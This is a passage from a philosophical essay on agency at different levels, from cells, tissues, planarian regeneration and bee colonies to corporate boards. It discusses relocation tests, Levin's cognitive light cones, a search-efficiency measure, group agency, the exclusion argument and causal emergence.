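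| Self-sufficient retrotransposon | Elsewhere in the cell | It encodes the proteins that copy it | Yes |
| Cell | Elsewhere in the body, or in water if free-living | Many kinds survive and some divide, but long motor neurons do not | Often |
| Tissue | Elsewhere in the body | It usually dies unless blood vessels reach it | Rarely |
| Organ | Elsewhere in the body | It fails unless surgeons reconnect it | Rarely |
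| Organism | Elsewhere in its habitat | It usually survives and reproduces | Usually |
| Honeybee colony | Another site | It carries on, as beekeepers who move hives know | Yes |

Bourrat and Barron speak only of candidate agents because they don't try to settle whether something like a cell really represents a goal. They also consider only the goals of surviving and reproducing. A cheetah chasing a gazelle has the goal of catching it, and arguably also of having offspring, but the two goals operate over very different timescales.

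The result depends on the environment we choose. Some retrotransposons can't make the copying proteins and rely on those made by others, so they pass the test only in a cell that contains them. Bourrat and Barron accept this and compare it to a familiar problem about probability. A man's chance of reaching 80 depends on whether we class him with all men, with smokers or with marathon runners, and there is no general rule for choosing the right class.

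They use the same point to deal with organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells. An organoid can live in a dish, which might seem to show that organs pass after all, but if the environment is the whole laboratory, an organoid placed at random will almost certainly die. This reply depends on how widely we define the environment. A bee colony would also die if its environment included lakes and it landed in one, and an organoid might pass if its environment were only the dish.

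The requirement to reproduce causes a different problem. A worker bee learns where flowers are and finds her way home, but she normally leaves reproduction to the queen. If we moved her to another part of the hive, she would keep working without reproducing, so strictly she fails the test, as a mule would. Bourrat and Barron say at one point that reproduction matters only where it applies, but they don't say when it applies. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that something has no goals.

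They most want to prevent the mistake of crediting a part with a goal that only the whole has, which they call a form of the metonymic fallacy. (Metonymy is using the name of one thing for something connected with it, as when people say "the Crown" for the government.) It can be useful to say that a heart beats in order to pump blood, but this doesn't make pumping blood the heart's own goal. Talk of purposes can also mislead people about whole animals. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring, and so missed that the workers collectively control her.

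### Goals of different sizes

Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, denies that we can identify this fallacy in advance, because he judges claims about goals by how well they help researchers predict and control the system. He also starts from goals instead of survival, proposing that an individual is defined by its ability to work towards "future states that are not true right now" but that its actions can bring about. The individual consists of whichever parts work together towards such a state. Levin and Resnik add that the goals of the whole must differ from those of the parts, either in scale or in the kind of problem they involve.

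Levin compares individuals by the most distant events, in space and time, that they can measure and try to control. He calls the region within those limits a cognitive light cone, after the region of space and time that light from an event can reach. A tick has a very small cone, because it has little memory and responds only to what is next to it. A dog remembers more, but probably can't concern itself with events next month or in the next town. A person can work for something that will happen on another continent after her death.

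One body can contain many such individuals, and their goals may conflict. Levin's main example is cancer. Healthy cells help maintain an organ for decades, often longer than any one of them lives. Levin suggests that a cell that loses electrical contact with its neighbours returns to the goals of a single-celled organism: to multiply and to move wherever conditions are best. Its goal shrinks from the size of an organ to that of a cell. Its time horizon shrinks too, because a tumour may kill the body it depends on within a year.

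Experiments support part of this account. When researchers changed the voltage of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles, pigment cells began to behave like a spreading cancer. The opposite change in voltage prevented tumours that human cancer genes would otherwise have caused. These results show that electrical signals affect whether cells become cancerous, but not that healthy cells share a goal, because the results would be the same if the signals only restrained cell division.

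Some tissues correct errors in their development, which is relevant to whether a group of cells can be an agent. When researchers disturbed the development of tadpoles so that their eyes, jaws and other features were in the wrong places, the features moved along unusual paths and mostly stopped once they formed a normal frog face. The tubules of a developing kidney normally have about ten cells around their circumference. When researchers made the cells abnormally large, single cells bent round on themselves to form tubules of the same diameter. Both cases show persistence and plasticity. It is reasonable to attribute the goal to a group of cells if no single cell could make the correction alone, and the layout of a face is not a property of any single cell.

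Levin also describes cells that make decisions as a group. If researchers disrupt the signals that distinguish left from right in a frog embryo, each side may develop as a left or a right side at random, but all the cells on one side go the same way. This shows coordination, which a group needs to pursue a large goal. But falling dominoes are coordinated too, so coordination alone doesn't show that a group has a goal.

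The size of a goal is hard to measure, and Levin calls his scheme only semi-quantitative. Suppose a thermostat keeps a seed vault cold for a century. Its goal lasts a hundred years if we count how long it maintains the temperature, but only a moment if we count how far ahead its mechanism predicts. The same ambiguity arises with cells that maintain an organ for decades, since each cell may respond only to present conditions.

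### Changing what a flatworm rebuilds

Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, a group of flatworms. Biologists have cut them up in almost every conceivable way, and according to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, most of these cuts lead to a complete worm because each piece regrows exactly what it lacks.

In a 2017 experiment, Fallon Durant and colleagues cut up worms and used a drug to temporarily block the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. The Allen Institute reports that 25% of the worms grew two heads and 72% grew one. The researchers first assumed that the drug had not affected the one-headed worms. But when they cut these worms up too, the pieces produced two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio. The altered one-headed worms differed from ordinary ones in the pattern of voltages across the body. The Scientist reports that they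 did not differ in tissue structure, in the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail, or in where their stem cells were.

*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes this pattern as a memory of a state that does not yet exist. The pattern doesn't match the worm's present body, which has one head, but it affects what the worm will build after an injury, much like the dial of a thermostat. The comparison is persuasive because the outcome changed when experimenters altered the pattern, even though the worms' genes stayed the same.

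The altered one-headed worms grew back with two heads only about a quarter of the time, whereas a dial set to "two heads" should produce two heads every time. The drug seems to have left these worms balanced between two outcomes, without a definite new target. The two-headed worms fit the dial comparison better. According to *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, they continue to grow back with two heads when cut in plain water, long after the drug has left their bodies.

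In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, beheaded worms of one species treated with a similar drug sometimes regrew heads shaped like those of three other species, although their genes were normal. Their brains and the distribution of their stem cells changed too. Similarly, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* reports that if a deer injures an antler at one point, an extra branch may grow there in later years, even though it has shed the original antler. Cells in the scalp must somehow retain the position of the wound for months.

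These findings show that something in the tissue stores information about a large-scale shape, but not how the cells use this information to determine when to stop growing. *Collective intelligence* proposes replacing half of a worm's stem cells with those of another species and then cutting off its head. The new head might match one species, fall between the two or keep changing from one shape to the other, and no existing model predicts which.

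### New heads for a new poison

Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise another experiment, in which Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019) exposed flatworms to barium, a poison that the worms' ancestors had probably seldom met. Barium blocks potassium channels, which nerve cells in particular need to control their voltage. About 83% of worms in a weak barium solution lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water they lost this tolerance, and barium then destroyed their heads again within 24 hours. About 2,700 gene transcripts, 2% of the total, were more active or less active than usual in the tolerant heads.

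*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* argues that worms are unlikely to have evolved a response to barium specifically, so their cells must somehow work out which genes to adjust. The worms lose their tolerance to barium in fresh water, which shows that the adjustment depends on current conditions and isn't a permanent genetic change. But worms may have evolved a general response to disturbed salt levels that also happens to work against barium.

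Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, studied worms individually, whereas the 2019 study had pooled them. They compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six undisturbed worms and six that had grown from tail pieces in ordinary water. Of 39,721 genes, only 132 differed in activity between the barium worms and the undisturbed worms, while 1,853 differed between the tail-grown worms and the undisturbed worms. Regrowing a body can therefore change the activity of many genes without any barium, and the 2019 study had not controlled for this.

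Ten of the 12 worms exposed to barium had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two may have had a second pattern. In a further experiment, worms kept alone while they regrew their heads differed consistently from worms kept in groups of 30 in only two transcripts. If each worm had searched for its own solution among a huge number of possibilities, we might expect more variety. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that worms may converge on just two solutions. A built-in response would explain the similarity equally well, and they allow that a successful response may be "intrinsically encoded".

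The barium experiments also provide less evidence than the two-headed worms about which level is the agent, because each cell might adjust its own channels without any contribution from the tissue as a whole. The number of heads is a property of the whole worm, so it can't be a single cell's goal in the same way.

### Measuring the efficiency of a search

Chis-Ciure and Levin try to put systems at every level on one scale. They describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of ranking the states, and how many steps ahead the system looks. They then compare the system with one that searches blindly:

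K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent).

Here τ_agent is the average time or energy the system needs to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the average for a searcher that chooses at random among the possible moves. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0. Each additional unit of K means the system is ten times more efficient.

Their first example is an amoeba that has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, towards a chemical. They estimate the blind searcher's time as L²/D, where L is the distance and D is the rate at which a randomly moving amoeba spreads out. With D at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, this gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster, and K, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is between 2.18 and 2.30.

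Another common formula, L²/2D, halves the blind searcher's time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00, which Chis-Ciure and Levin regard as a small change. But for an amoeba that wanders along a line, that formula holds only if there is a wall immediately behind the starting point. With the wall 900 micrometres further back, the average time is 19 times as long and K rises to about 3.2. On an endless line, the average time and K are both infinite. K therefore depends on how much space the blind searcher can wander in.

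Their other example is the flatworm in barium. They suppose that a worm must change the activity of exactly ten of the 2,700 genes, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If each of 100,000 stem cells tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a conservative estimate, partly because they limit the blind searcher to genes that the worms did adjust. But the result depends largely on how many genes have to change, which nobody knows. The same calculation with other numbers of genes gives the following.

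| Genes to choose from | Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2,700 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 2,700 | 10 | 21.3 |
| 2,700 | 20 | 43.7 |
| 132 | 10 | 8.0 |

If only two genes mattered, blind search would take about 46 days, hardly longer than the worms took. The last row uses the number of genes that Kapsetaki and colleagues found. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the later one measured whole worms instead of heads, but the difference shows how sensitive K is to the number of genes. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works and that getting nine of the ten genes right doesn't help. If each correct change made a cell slightly healthier, even simple trial and error could find the ten genes one at a time.

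Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as its baseline, but think it has the advantage of forcing researchers to state their assumptions. K is useful for comparing two systems that face the same problem under the same assumptions. But the figures of 2 and 21 don't show that flatworms are more intelligent than amoebae, because the two baselines have nothing in common.

A high K isn't a sign of agency either. A ball rolling into a bowl reaches the bottom much faster than a random walker would, so it has a positive K if the walker can go uphill. If we count uphill moves as physically impossible, the walker can also only go down, and most of the ball's advantage disappears.

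### When a whole does better by its parts

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, considers only whether a whole has more agency than its parts, not whether a cell or a tissue is an agent in any absolute sense. To find out, we assign goals to the parts, then check whether they achieve those goals better with the whole's organisation than without it.

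A ball on hilly ground rolls into the nearest hollow and stays there, even if a deeper one lies over the next rise. A system that climbs that rise to reach the deeper hollow accepts a short-term loss for a long-term gain. To do this reliably, it needs information about the landscape, because climbing in random directions would seldom help. A ball with momentum has a little of this ability, since it can roll over a small rise, but it retains nothing from its past except its current speed and direction.

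A system with several parts can get stuck because no part can improve its own position alone. Suppose three cells can each feed alone or pool their efforts. A cell that feeds alone gets 4 units of food. A cell that pools gets 2 units if neither of the others pools, 5 if one does, and 8 if both do.

| Cells that pool | Food for each cell that pools | Food for each cell that feeds alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
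| 0 | – | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | – | 24 |

If all three cells feed alone, none will switch to pooling, because the first to do so would drop from 4 units to 2. Suppose that chemical signals between the cells make one of them pool anyway. The total falls from 12 to 10. A second cell then gains by joining, going from 4 units to 5, and the third goes from 4 to 8. Each cell ends up with twice the food it started with. By Watson's standard, the three cells with their signals have more agency than the same cells without them.

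Watson argues that a system can acquire such an organisation by itself, so the credit need not go to whoever designed the signals. Occasional shocks put the parts into random states, from which they settle again. The connections between the parts gradually change to favour the combinations they settle into most often.

Suppose each cell in the example starts in a random state, and the cells take turns in random order, each switching if that would bring it more food. They all end up pooling three times out of four, and all feeding alone the rest of the time. Connections that favour the more common outcome therefore favour pooling, the better one. Eventually the cells may pool even from starting points that used to leave them feeding alone.

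This works only if the parts find good outcomes more often than bad ones. Watson says this is generally true when the conflicts are between pairs of parts. But suppose a cell that pools gets 8 units if all three pool and only 2 otherwise. From random starting points, all three cells would pool only one time in four, and the same kind of learning would strengthen the worse outcome.

The result also depends on how we add up the interests of the parts. If one cell starved while the other two got 12 units each, the total would still be 24. Bodies have a similar conflict, since most human cells leave no descendants once the body dies. Watson counts a multicellular organism as a success for its cells, because cells without its organisation don't normally form colonies of tens of trillions that survive for decades on dry land. The cells benefit as a group, but a skin cell that dies within weeks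 gets little of that benefit. Watson accepts that a different choice of parts or goals would give a different answer.

### Why the accounts differ over tissues

Under all three accounts, an organism or a bee colony can be an agent, or at least a candidate, but the accounts differ on systems below the level of the organism.

| System | Relocation test | Levin's account | Watson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
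| Cell in a body | Often a candidate | An agent with small goals | Depends on whether it resolves conflicts between its own parts |
| Tissue | Rarely a candidate | An agent if it restores a large-scale pattern | Has agency beyond its cells if they do better because of its organisation |

Even the cell's status as an agent is disputed. Newman, Benítez and colleagues, in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, hold that no cell in an animal is ever an independent agent, because it lives in a group throughout development. They think social amoebae are better for studying how agency moves between levels, because researchers can observe the same cells living separately and then as a group.

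The accounts disagree most about tissues, because a tissue can depend completely on a body and still correct its own errors. A skin graft dies if no blood vessels reach it, so skin fails the relocation test. But a hospital patient on a ventilator would also die if moved to a random place in the building, and she can still decide what to watch on television. The relocation test measures independence, while Levin's account is about control, and a system can have either without the other.

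The contrast between tissues and organisms is less clear in flatworms. A piece of flatworm can grow into a whole worm in plain water, so it passes the relocation test if water counts as its normal environment. But the piece contains stem cells that can replace everything it lacks, so it is more like a small, incomplete organism than a piece of skin. The two-headed worms are therefore weaker evidence for goals in tissues than they first appear. Frog faces and kidney tubules are better evidence because these tissues can't live alone.

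To find out which level a goal belongs to, we can disturb the goal state and look for the smallest system that still restores it. A piece of flatworm can restore a missing head, but a single skin cell can't. An isolated heart can't restore a body's blood pressure, so this method avoids the error that Bourrat and Barron warn about. It also allows several levels to have goals at once, as Levin claims.

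One system can pursue a goal while another benefits. A worker bee that stings a bear usually dies, and the colony keeps its honey. The colony's survival is at stake, but the individual bee finds the bear and changes course if the bear moves.

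## Organisations, and the objection that only the parts act

Directors on a company board, unlike bees in a colony, can say what they believe and vote on what to do, so we can precisely compare the group's views with its members' views. The two can differ, and some philosophers take this as evidence that the group is an agent too.

### When a group disagrees with its members

Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and it acts to bring the world closer to its goals. It must also be roughly rational, meaning that its beliefs fit the evidence and don't contradict one another, and that it acts on them. List and Pettit think well-organised firms, courts and states can meet these conditions.

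Many groups that act together don't meet the criteria for agency. Two people carrying a sofa share an intention, but *Do group agents have free will?* (List, 2023) treats the two people as the only agents. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds that members must go along with an authorised spokesperson or some other common voice, so that the group can make commitments and honour them.

Consistency is the hardest condition for a group to meet. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should install a safety device if and only if the danger is serious and the device works.

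| Director | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Should we install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but if the board adopted the majority's answer to every question, it would inconsistently accept both reasons for installing the device and refuse to install it.

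List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions connected in this way, no voting rule can do all of the following.

- Accept any combination of views, provided that each member is consistent.
- Always give the group a complete and consistent set of views.
- Give every member equal weight.
- Settle each question using only the votes on that question, and in the same way for every question.

List and Pettit prefer to give up the last requirement. The board could vote only on the danger and the device, and accept whatever conclusion follows. It would then install the device even though two of the three directors oppose it. In a version List describes, there is a further condition, that the firm can afford the device. Each director rejects a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one, and the board installs a device that no director thinks it should install.

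The board's view still depends on its members' views. But *Group agency and supervenience* (2010) points out that it depends on their whole set of judgments, not on what they think about that one question.

### Is it still the members' doing?

A sceptic can reply that anyone who knows the directors' votes and the rule can work out what the board will do. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. A group may often have to believe what few of its members believe, but it doesn't follow that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about the members, or impossible to predict from them.

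This is right about the example, because the table contains everything we need for the prediction. But the prediction uses the rule as well as the votes. If the board voted directly on whether to install the device, the same three directors would reject it. A list of what each director thinks about the danger and the device therefore leaves out how the firm combines their opinions, which can change the decision.

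The directors may also vote dishonestly. Suppose Ben knows that the board will vote only on the danger and the device, and he mainly wants to stop the installation. He can vote that the danger is not serious, although he believes that it is. Carol votes the same way, so the board rejects the device. The board now has the view that Ben and Carol wanted it to have, and the rule for combining votes has not overridden them. List cites Lars Moen's argument that we have to look at individuals to explain such strategic behaviour. List accepts this for some purposes, but argues that we still need group agents for others. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behaviour by supposing that it maximises profit, and have no neat way to translate this into claims about each employee.

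*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes a way to test the idea on the US Supreme Court. Sometimes the Court's stated reasoning includes premises that only a minority of its judges support. If judges in later cases gave these premises as much weight as those that a majority supports, that would suggest the Court has a mind of its own. If they gave them less weight, the Court's views would look more like a summary of its judges' views. But either result would be indirect evidence about the Court itself, because it would partly reflect how later judges choose to read the Court's decisions.

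Counterfactual adaptation suggests a more direct test. Suppose a firm lowers its prices whenever customers become more sensitive to price, and keeps doing so as new people replace its staff and directors. Suppose also that it stops adapting when someone abolishes the system that passes sales figures to the people who set prices. The adaptation then depends more on how the firm is organised than on any particular person.

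### The exclusion argument

Even if a group has views of its own, those views may have no effects. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument of this kind about minds and brains, and we can apply it to the board. The argument uses *supervenience*. One thing supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does too.

1. The board's decision supervenes on what its members do, given the firm's rules.
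2. The decision is not identical to this particular pattern of votes, since other patterns would have produced the same decision.
3. What the members and staff do is sufficient for the firm to install the device.
4. If one thing is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that supervenes on it also causes that effect.
5. Therefore, the board's decision does not cause the installation.

In Kim's original argument, the third premise comes from the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The fourth is the *exclusion principle*. Versions of it make an exception for overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim at once and either alone would have been fatal.

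The same argument would apply to people. A director's intention supervenes on the state of her brain, so by the same reasoning her intention would have nothing left to cause. Anyone who uses the argument to deny that companies act, but thinks that people do, has to explain why it applies only to companies.

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject the fourth premise. They think a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. This means that, in situations relevantly similar to the actual one, the effect must occur whenever the cause is present and never when the cause is absent.

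They use Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being red makes the difference to whether the pigeon pecks. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck but doesn't make the difference, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

Now suppose a board of nine votes seven to two in favour of installing the device. If one of the seven had voted against, the vote would have been six to three and the firm would still have installed it. The exact pattern of votes is therefore too specific to be the cause. The board's decision has the right degree of detail, because without it the firm would not have installed the device.

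List and Menzies prove that the two levels do not always compete. If the rules required all nine directors to agree, any change in the votes would block the decision, so the exact pattern of votes and the decision would both make a difference. The lower level can also exclude the higher one. If a newspaper reports that the board is divided, the cause is the split between the directors, because a unanimous decision to install the device would not have produced the story.

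This reply depends on which alternatives we consider. If the experimenter owned only a crimson target and a blue one, a target that wasn't crimson would be blue and the pigeon wouldn't peck at it, so being crimson would make a difference. List and Menzies assume that the closest alternatives are other shades of red. That is reasonable for a pigeon trained on many shades, but their definition doesn't guarantee that the closest alternatives will be red.

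Kim would also object that a real cause *produces* its effect, and that only the lower level produces anything. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly. It can't just mean being sufficient for an effect, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant but doesn't cause it. In any case, the criteria of agency discussed so far concern what would happen if things were different, not production. If a different decision by the board would have led to a different result in the factory, the board meets the difference-making criterion, though like a thermostat it may still fail the others.

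### Open options above fixed parts

Another objection is that if physical laws fix everything a firm's members do, the firm could not have decided otherwise. List replies in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2014) by distinguishing what is physically possible from what is possible for an agent. He restates the view in *Agential possibilities* (2023) and applies it to groups in the paper on group agents.

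Suppose a firm hasn't decided whether to enter a new market, and two detailed states of its members, s1 and s2, both count as the firm being undecided.

```
  In full detail               At the level of the firm

  s1 -----> enters                          +--> enters
                             undecided -----|
  s2 -----> stays out                       +--> stays out
```

On the left, each state has only one possible successor. On the right, the same facts leave two futures open, because "undecided" covers both s1 and s2. List holds that claims about a firm's options refer to the right-hand side, since the social sciences describe firms at that level. He sees no reason to think that the members themselves are deterministic, but his argument works even if they are. If he is right, the logic of "seeing to it that", which requires histories to branch, could apply to agents in a deterministic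 world.

One worry is that the branching only reflects missing detail, because the firm is in fact in either s1 or s2, and that state settles the outcome. The description "a coin in the air" also leaves two futures open, but the coin has no choice. List accepts that the weather has higher-level possibilities too, so open options of this kind can't be enough for agency. He also requires that the system have intentions and that they make a difference to what it does. The branching therefore removes an objection to group agency but isn't evidence for it.

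List allows that someone could refute him by showing that physical determinism prevents an agent from doing otherwise. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, tries to show this with a simple probabilistic model, using assumptions he thinks List is committed to. Much of the disagreement is about whether we may include the detailed physical state when we ask what an agent can do. Only one outcome is possible if we include it, but there may be several if we hold fixed only the agent's own state.

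### Causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way to measure whether a higher level can have more causal power than the level below it. They called this *causal emergence*. Their measure, *effective information*, is the number of bits that we learn about a system's next state by knowing which state we put it in, if we put it in every state equally often:

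EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state we set).

Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to each of those three states with equal probability, so it may stay where it is. If it is in state 4, it always stays there.

If we set each state a quarter of the time, each state also follows a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Setting state 4 leaves no uncertainty about what comes next, while setting any other state leaves three equally likely outcomes, an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

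We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and relabel state 4 as B. A is always followed by A, and B by B. If we set the system to A half the time and to B half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing which one we set removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, more than at the lower level.

The main criticism is that the comparison changes the interventions as well as the level. We put the system in group A three quarters of the time at the lower level, but only half the time at the higher level. If we use the same interventions at both levels, the difference disappears.

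| How often we set each state | Four separate states | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states a quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| States 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each, and state 4 half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel and colleagues compare the top left of this table with the bottom right. Grouping states can't increase the information if the interventions stay the same, because it only discards detail. Empowerment avoids the problem by using whichever distribution gives the most information, so both levels score 1 bit.

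A defender can say that setting every state equally often is neutral, because it doesn't depend on how often the system visits each state. But what counts as every state depends on the level of description, since setting A and B equally often means setting states 1 and 4 unequally often. The example does show that the differences between states 1, 2 and 3 don't affect what happens next. This is a good reason to describe the system in terms of A and B, just as we say that the pigeon pecks at red and not at crimson, but it is not evidence that A has a power its members lack.

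### One simulated agent at two levels

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) compares two levels of a simulated agent that plays a simple game. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and the agent moves left or right to catch those that are 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those that are 4 or 5. It has two sensors and succeeds 97.7% of the time.

At the higher level, the agent consists of seven elements: two sensors, two motors, and three elements between them called A, B and C. Earlier work had produced this network through simulated evolution. At the lower level, the agent consists of 72 simple components, mostly logic gates. Each element apart from the sensors contains 10 to 17 of these components, and its state is that of its output gate at every fourth step.

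The researchers used integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, Φ, measures how far a system constrains its own past and future states as a whole. To calculate Φ, we cut the system where a cut makes the least difference and measure how much its causal structure changes. If influence runs only one way between two parts of a system, Φ is zero. The sensors only send signals to A, B and C, and the motors only receive signals from them, so under the theory the agent's boundary encloses only A, B and C.

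The 43 gates that make up A, B and C have a Φ of 0.032. When Albantakis and colleagues described them as three elements, Φ was higher, although they made the same cut. At the level of gates, the cut affects only the two gates on either side of it, but at the level of elements it also changes how A and C affect B.

They then asked why the agent moved left on one occasion, which happens when one motor is on and the other is off. At the lower level, the first motor's output gate came on because both of its inputs were on, and the second motor's output gate stayed off because one of its inputs was off. The two gates share no inputs, so nothing at the previous step explains why the two events occurred together. At the higher level, an earlier combination in which a sensor and A were off and C was on does explain this. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the move as a whole has a cause only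 at the higher level.

This conclusion seems to depend partly on time. One higher-level step lasts as long as four lower-level steps. When the researchers traced the causes of the move back through the gates, they found that the most important were the output gates of A, B and C, which feed both motors. A reductionist could therefore say that the move has a common cause among the gates, a few steps earlier than those covered in the first analysis. Albantakis and colleagues could reply that picking out those gates and moments amounts to adopting the higher-level description.

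The researchers also designed the gates to reproduce the larger network, so the simulation shows that Φ can be greater at a higher level, not that it usually is. They grant that the gates are enough to simulate and predict everything the agent does, but deny that the gates are enough to explain it.

### Laws at two levels

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, think that all these replies to the exclusion argument concede too much. If a higher-level state supervenes on lower-level states, nobody can change it without changing them. No experiment could then show that the higher level has effects of its own, and a measure of information such as Hoel's can't show it either. They put the problem in a formula. Let x be the lower-level state and let X = b(x) be the higher-level state that it determines. If both affect what happens next,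 then

x_{t+1} = p(x_t, X_t) = p(x_t, b(x_t)),

which depends only on x_t. We can leave X out of the law without losing anything.

They conclude that an agent needs something at the higher level that does *not* supervene on the lower level and that changes by its own law. They propose a list of symbols that specifies an equation. The lower level uses feedback to make the equation true, and the higher level can replace the equation with another.

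For example, let X be the operation of doubling a number and Y the operation of adding b, where b is a lower-level quantity that feedback can adjust. Suppose the equation is XY = YX, so the order of the operations should not matter. Starting from a number d, adding b and then doubling gives 2d + 2b, while doubling and then adding b gives 2d + b. The difference is b, so feedback reduces b to 0. Now suppose the higher level changes the equation to X = Y, and the input is 4. Doubling gives 8 and adding b gives 4 + b, so feedback raises b to 4. Rearranging the symbols changed the value that b moves towards without directly altering b.

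Ohmura and colleagues identify the law that rearranges the symbols with the "I" that starts an action. They distinguish four levels of agency, from lowest to highest: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and this kind of self-determination. Their standard is thus stricter than counterfactual adaptation, and it concerns how a system works inside rather than how it would behave.

However, a real system has to store the symbols somewhere, such as in a computer's memory or in neurons. If we count that storage as part of the lower level, a single law covers the whole system, and we can leave out the higher level as before. The symbols are therefore independent only of a lower level that excludes their storage. Ohmura and colleagues correctly insist that their model breaks no physical laws, but a short computer program could carry out the example above, and few people would say that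 it contains an "I". Ohmura and colleagues also admit that it is not yet clear how a system would settle on meaningful goals, or how an experimenter could intervene on such symbols in a brain.

A firm fits the model in some ways. Managers might order two factories to keep their costs equal, and later to keep their output equal, while the staff make the adjustments. But if the managers count as parts, their orders supervene on what the parts do. Whether the firm determines itself then depends on where we draw the line between the levels.

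### Agents at both levels

Agency at one level does not generally exclude agency at another. The exclusion principle is about rival causes of a single effect, and List and Menzies show that even then both levels can make a difference. An organisation and its members also usually have different goals, which we can test separately by checking whether each adapts when the results of its own actions change. A shop may stop offering discounts if its customers stop caring about price, and an assistant may go home at five if the shop stops paying overtime.

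A single event can be an action of both an organisation and one of its members. When a manager signs a contract, she does her job and the firm buys a building. Like the sinking of the *Bismarck* in Davidson's example, the signing has two descriptions, but here each attributes the action to a different agent. Blaming the firm for a bad contract therefore doesn't excuse the manager.

Integrated information theory allows each element to contribute to only one conscious entity. But Albantakis and colleagues apply this rule to consciousness, not to autonomy. In their simulation, A, B and C have a boundary with the rest of the world, and so do the 43 gates inside them. List thinks that organisations are not conscious but can still be agents.

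However, some apparent group agents are only one person. Suppose the owner of a small company sets every price herself. Replacing all her staff would not change how the goods are priced, but replacing her would make the prices follow the new owner's aims. So the goal behind the prices is the owner's, and the company is her means of pursuing it.
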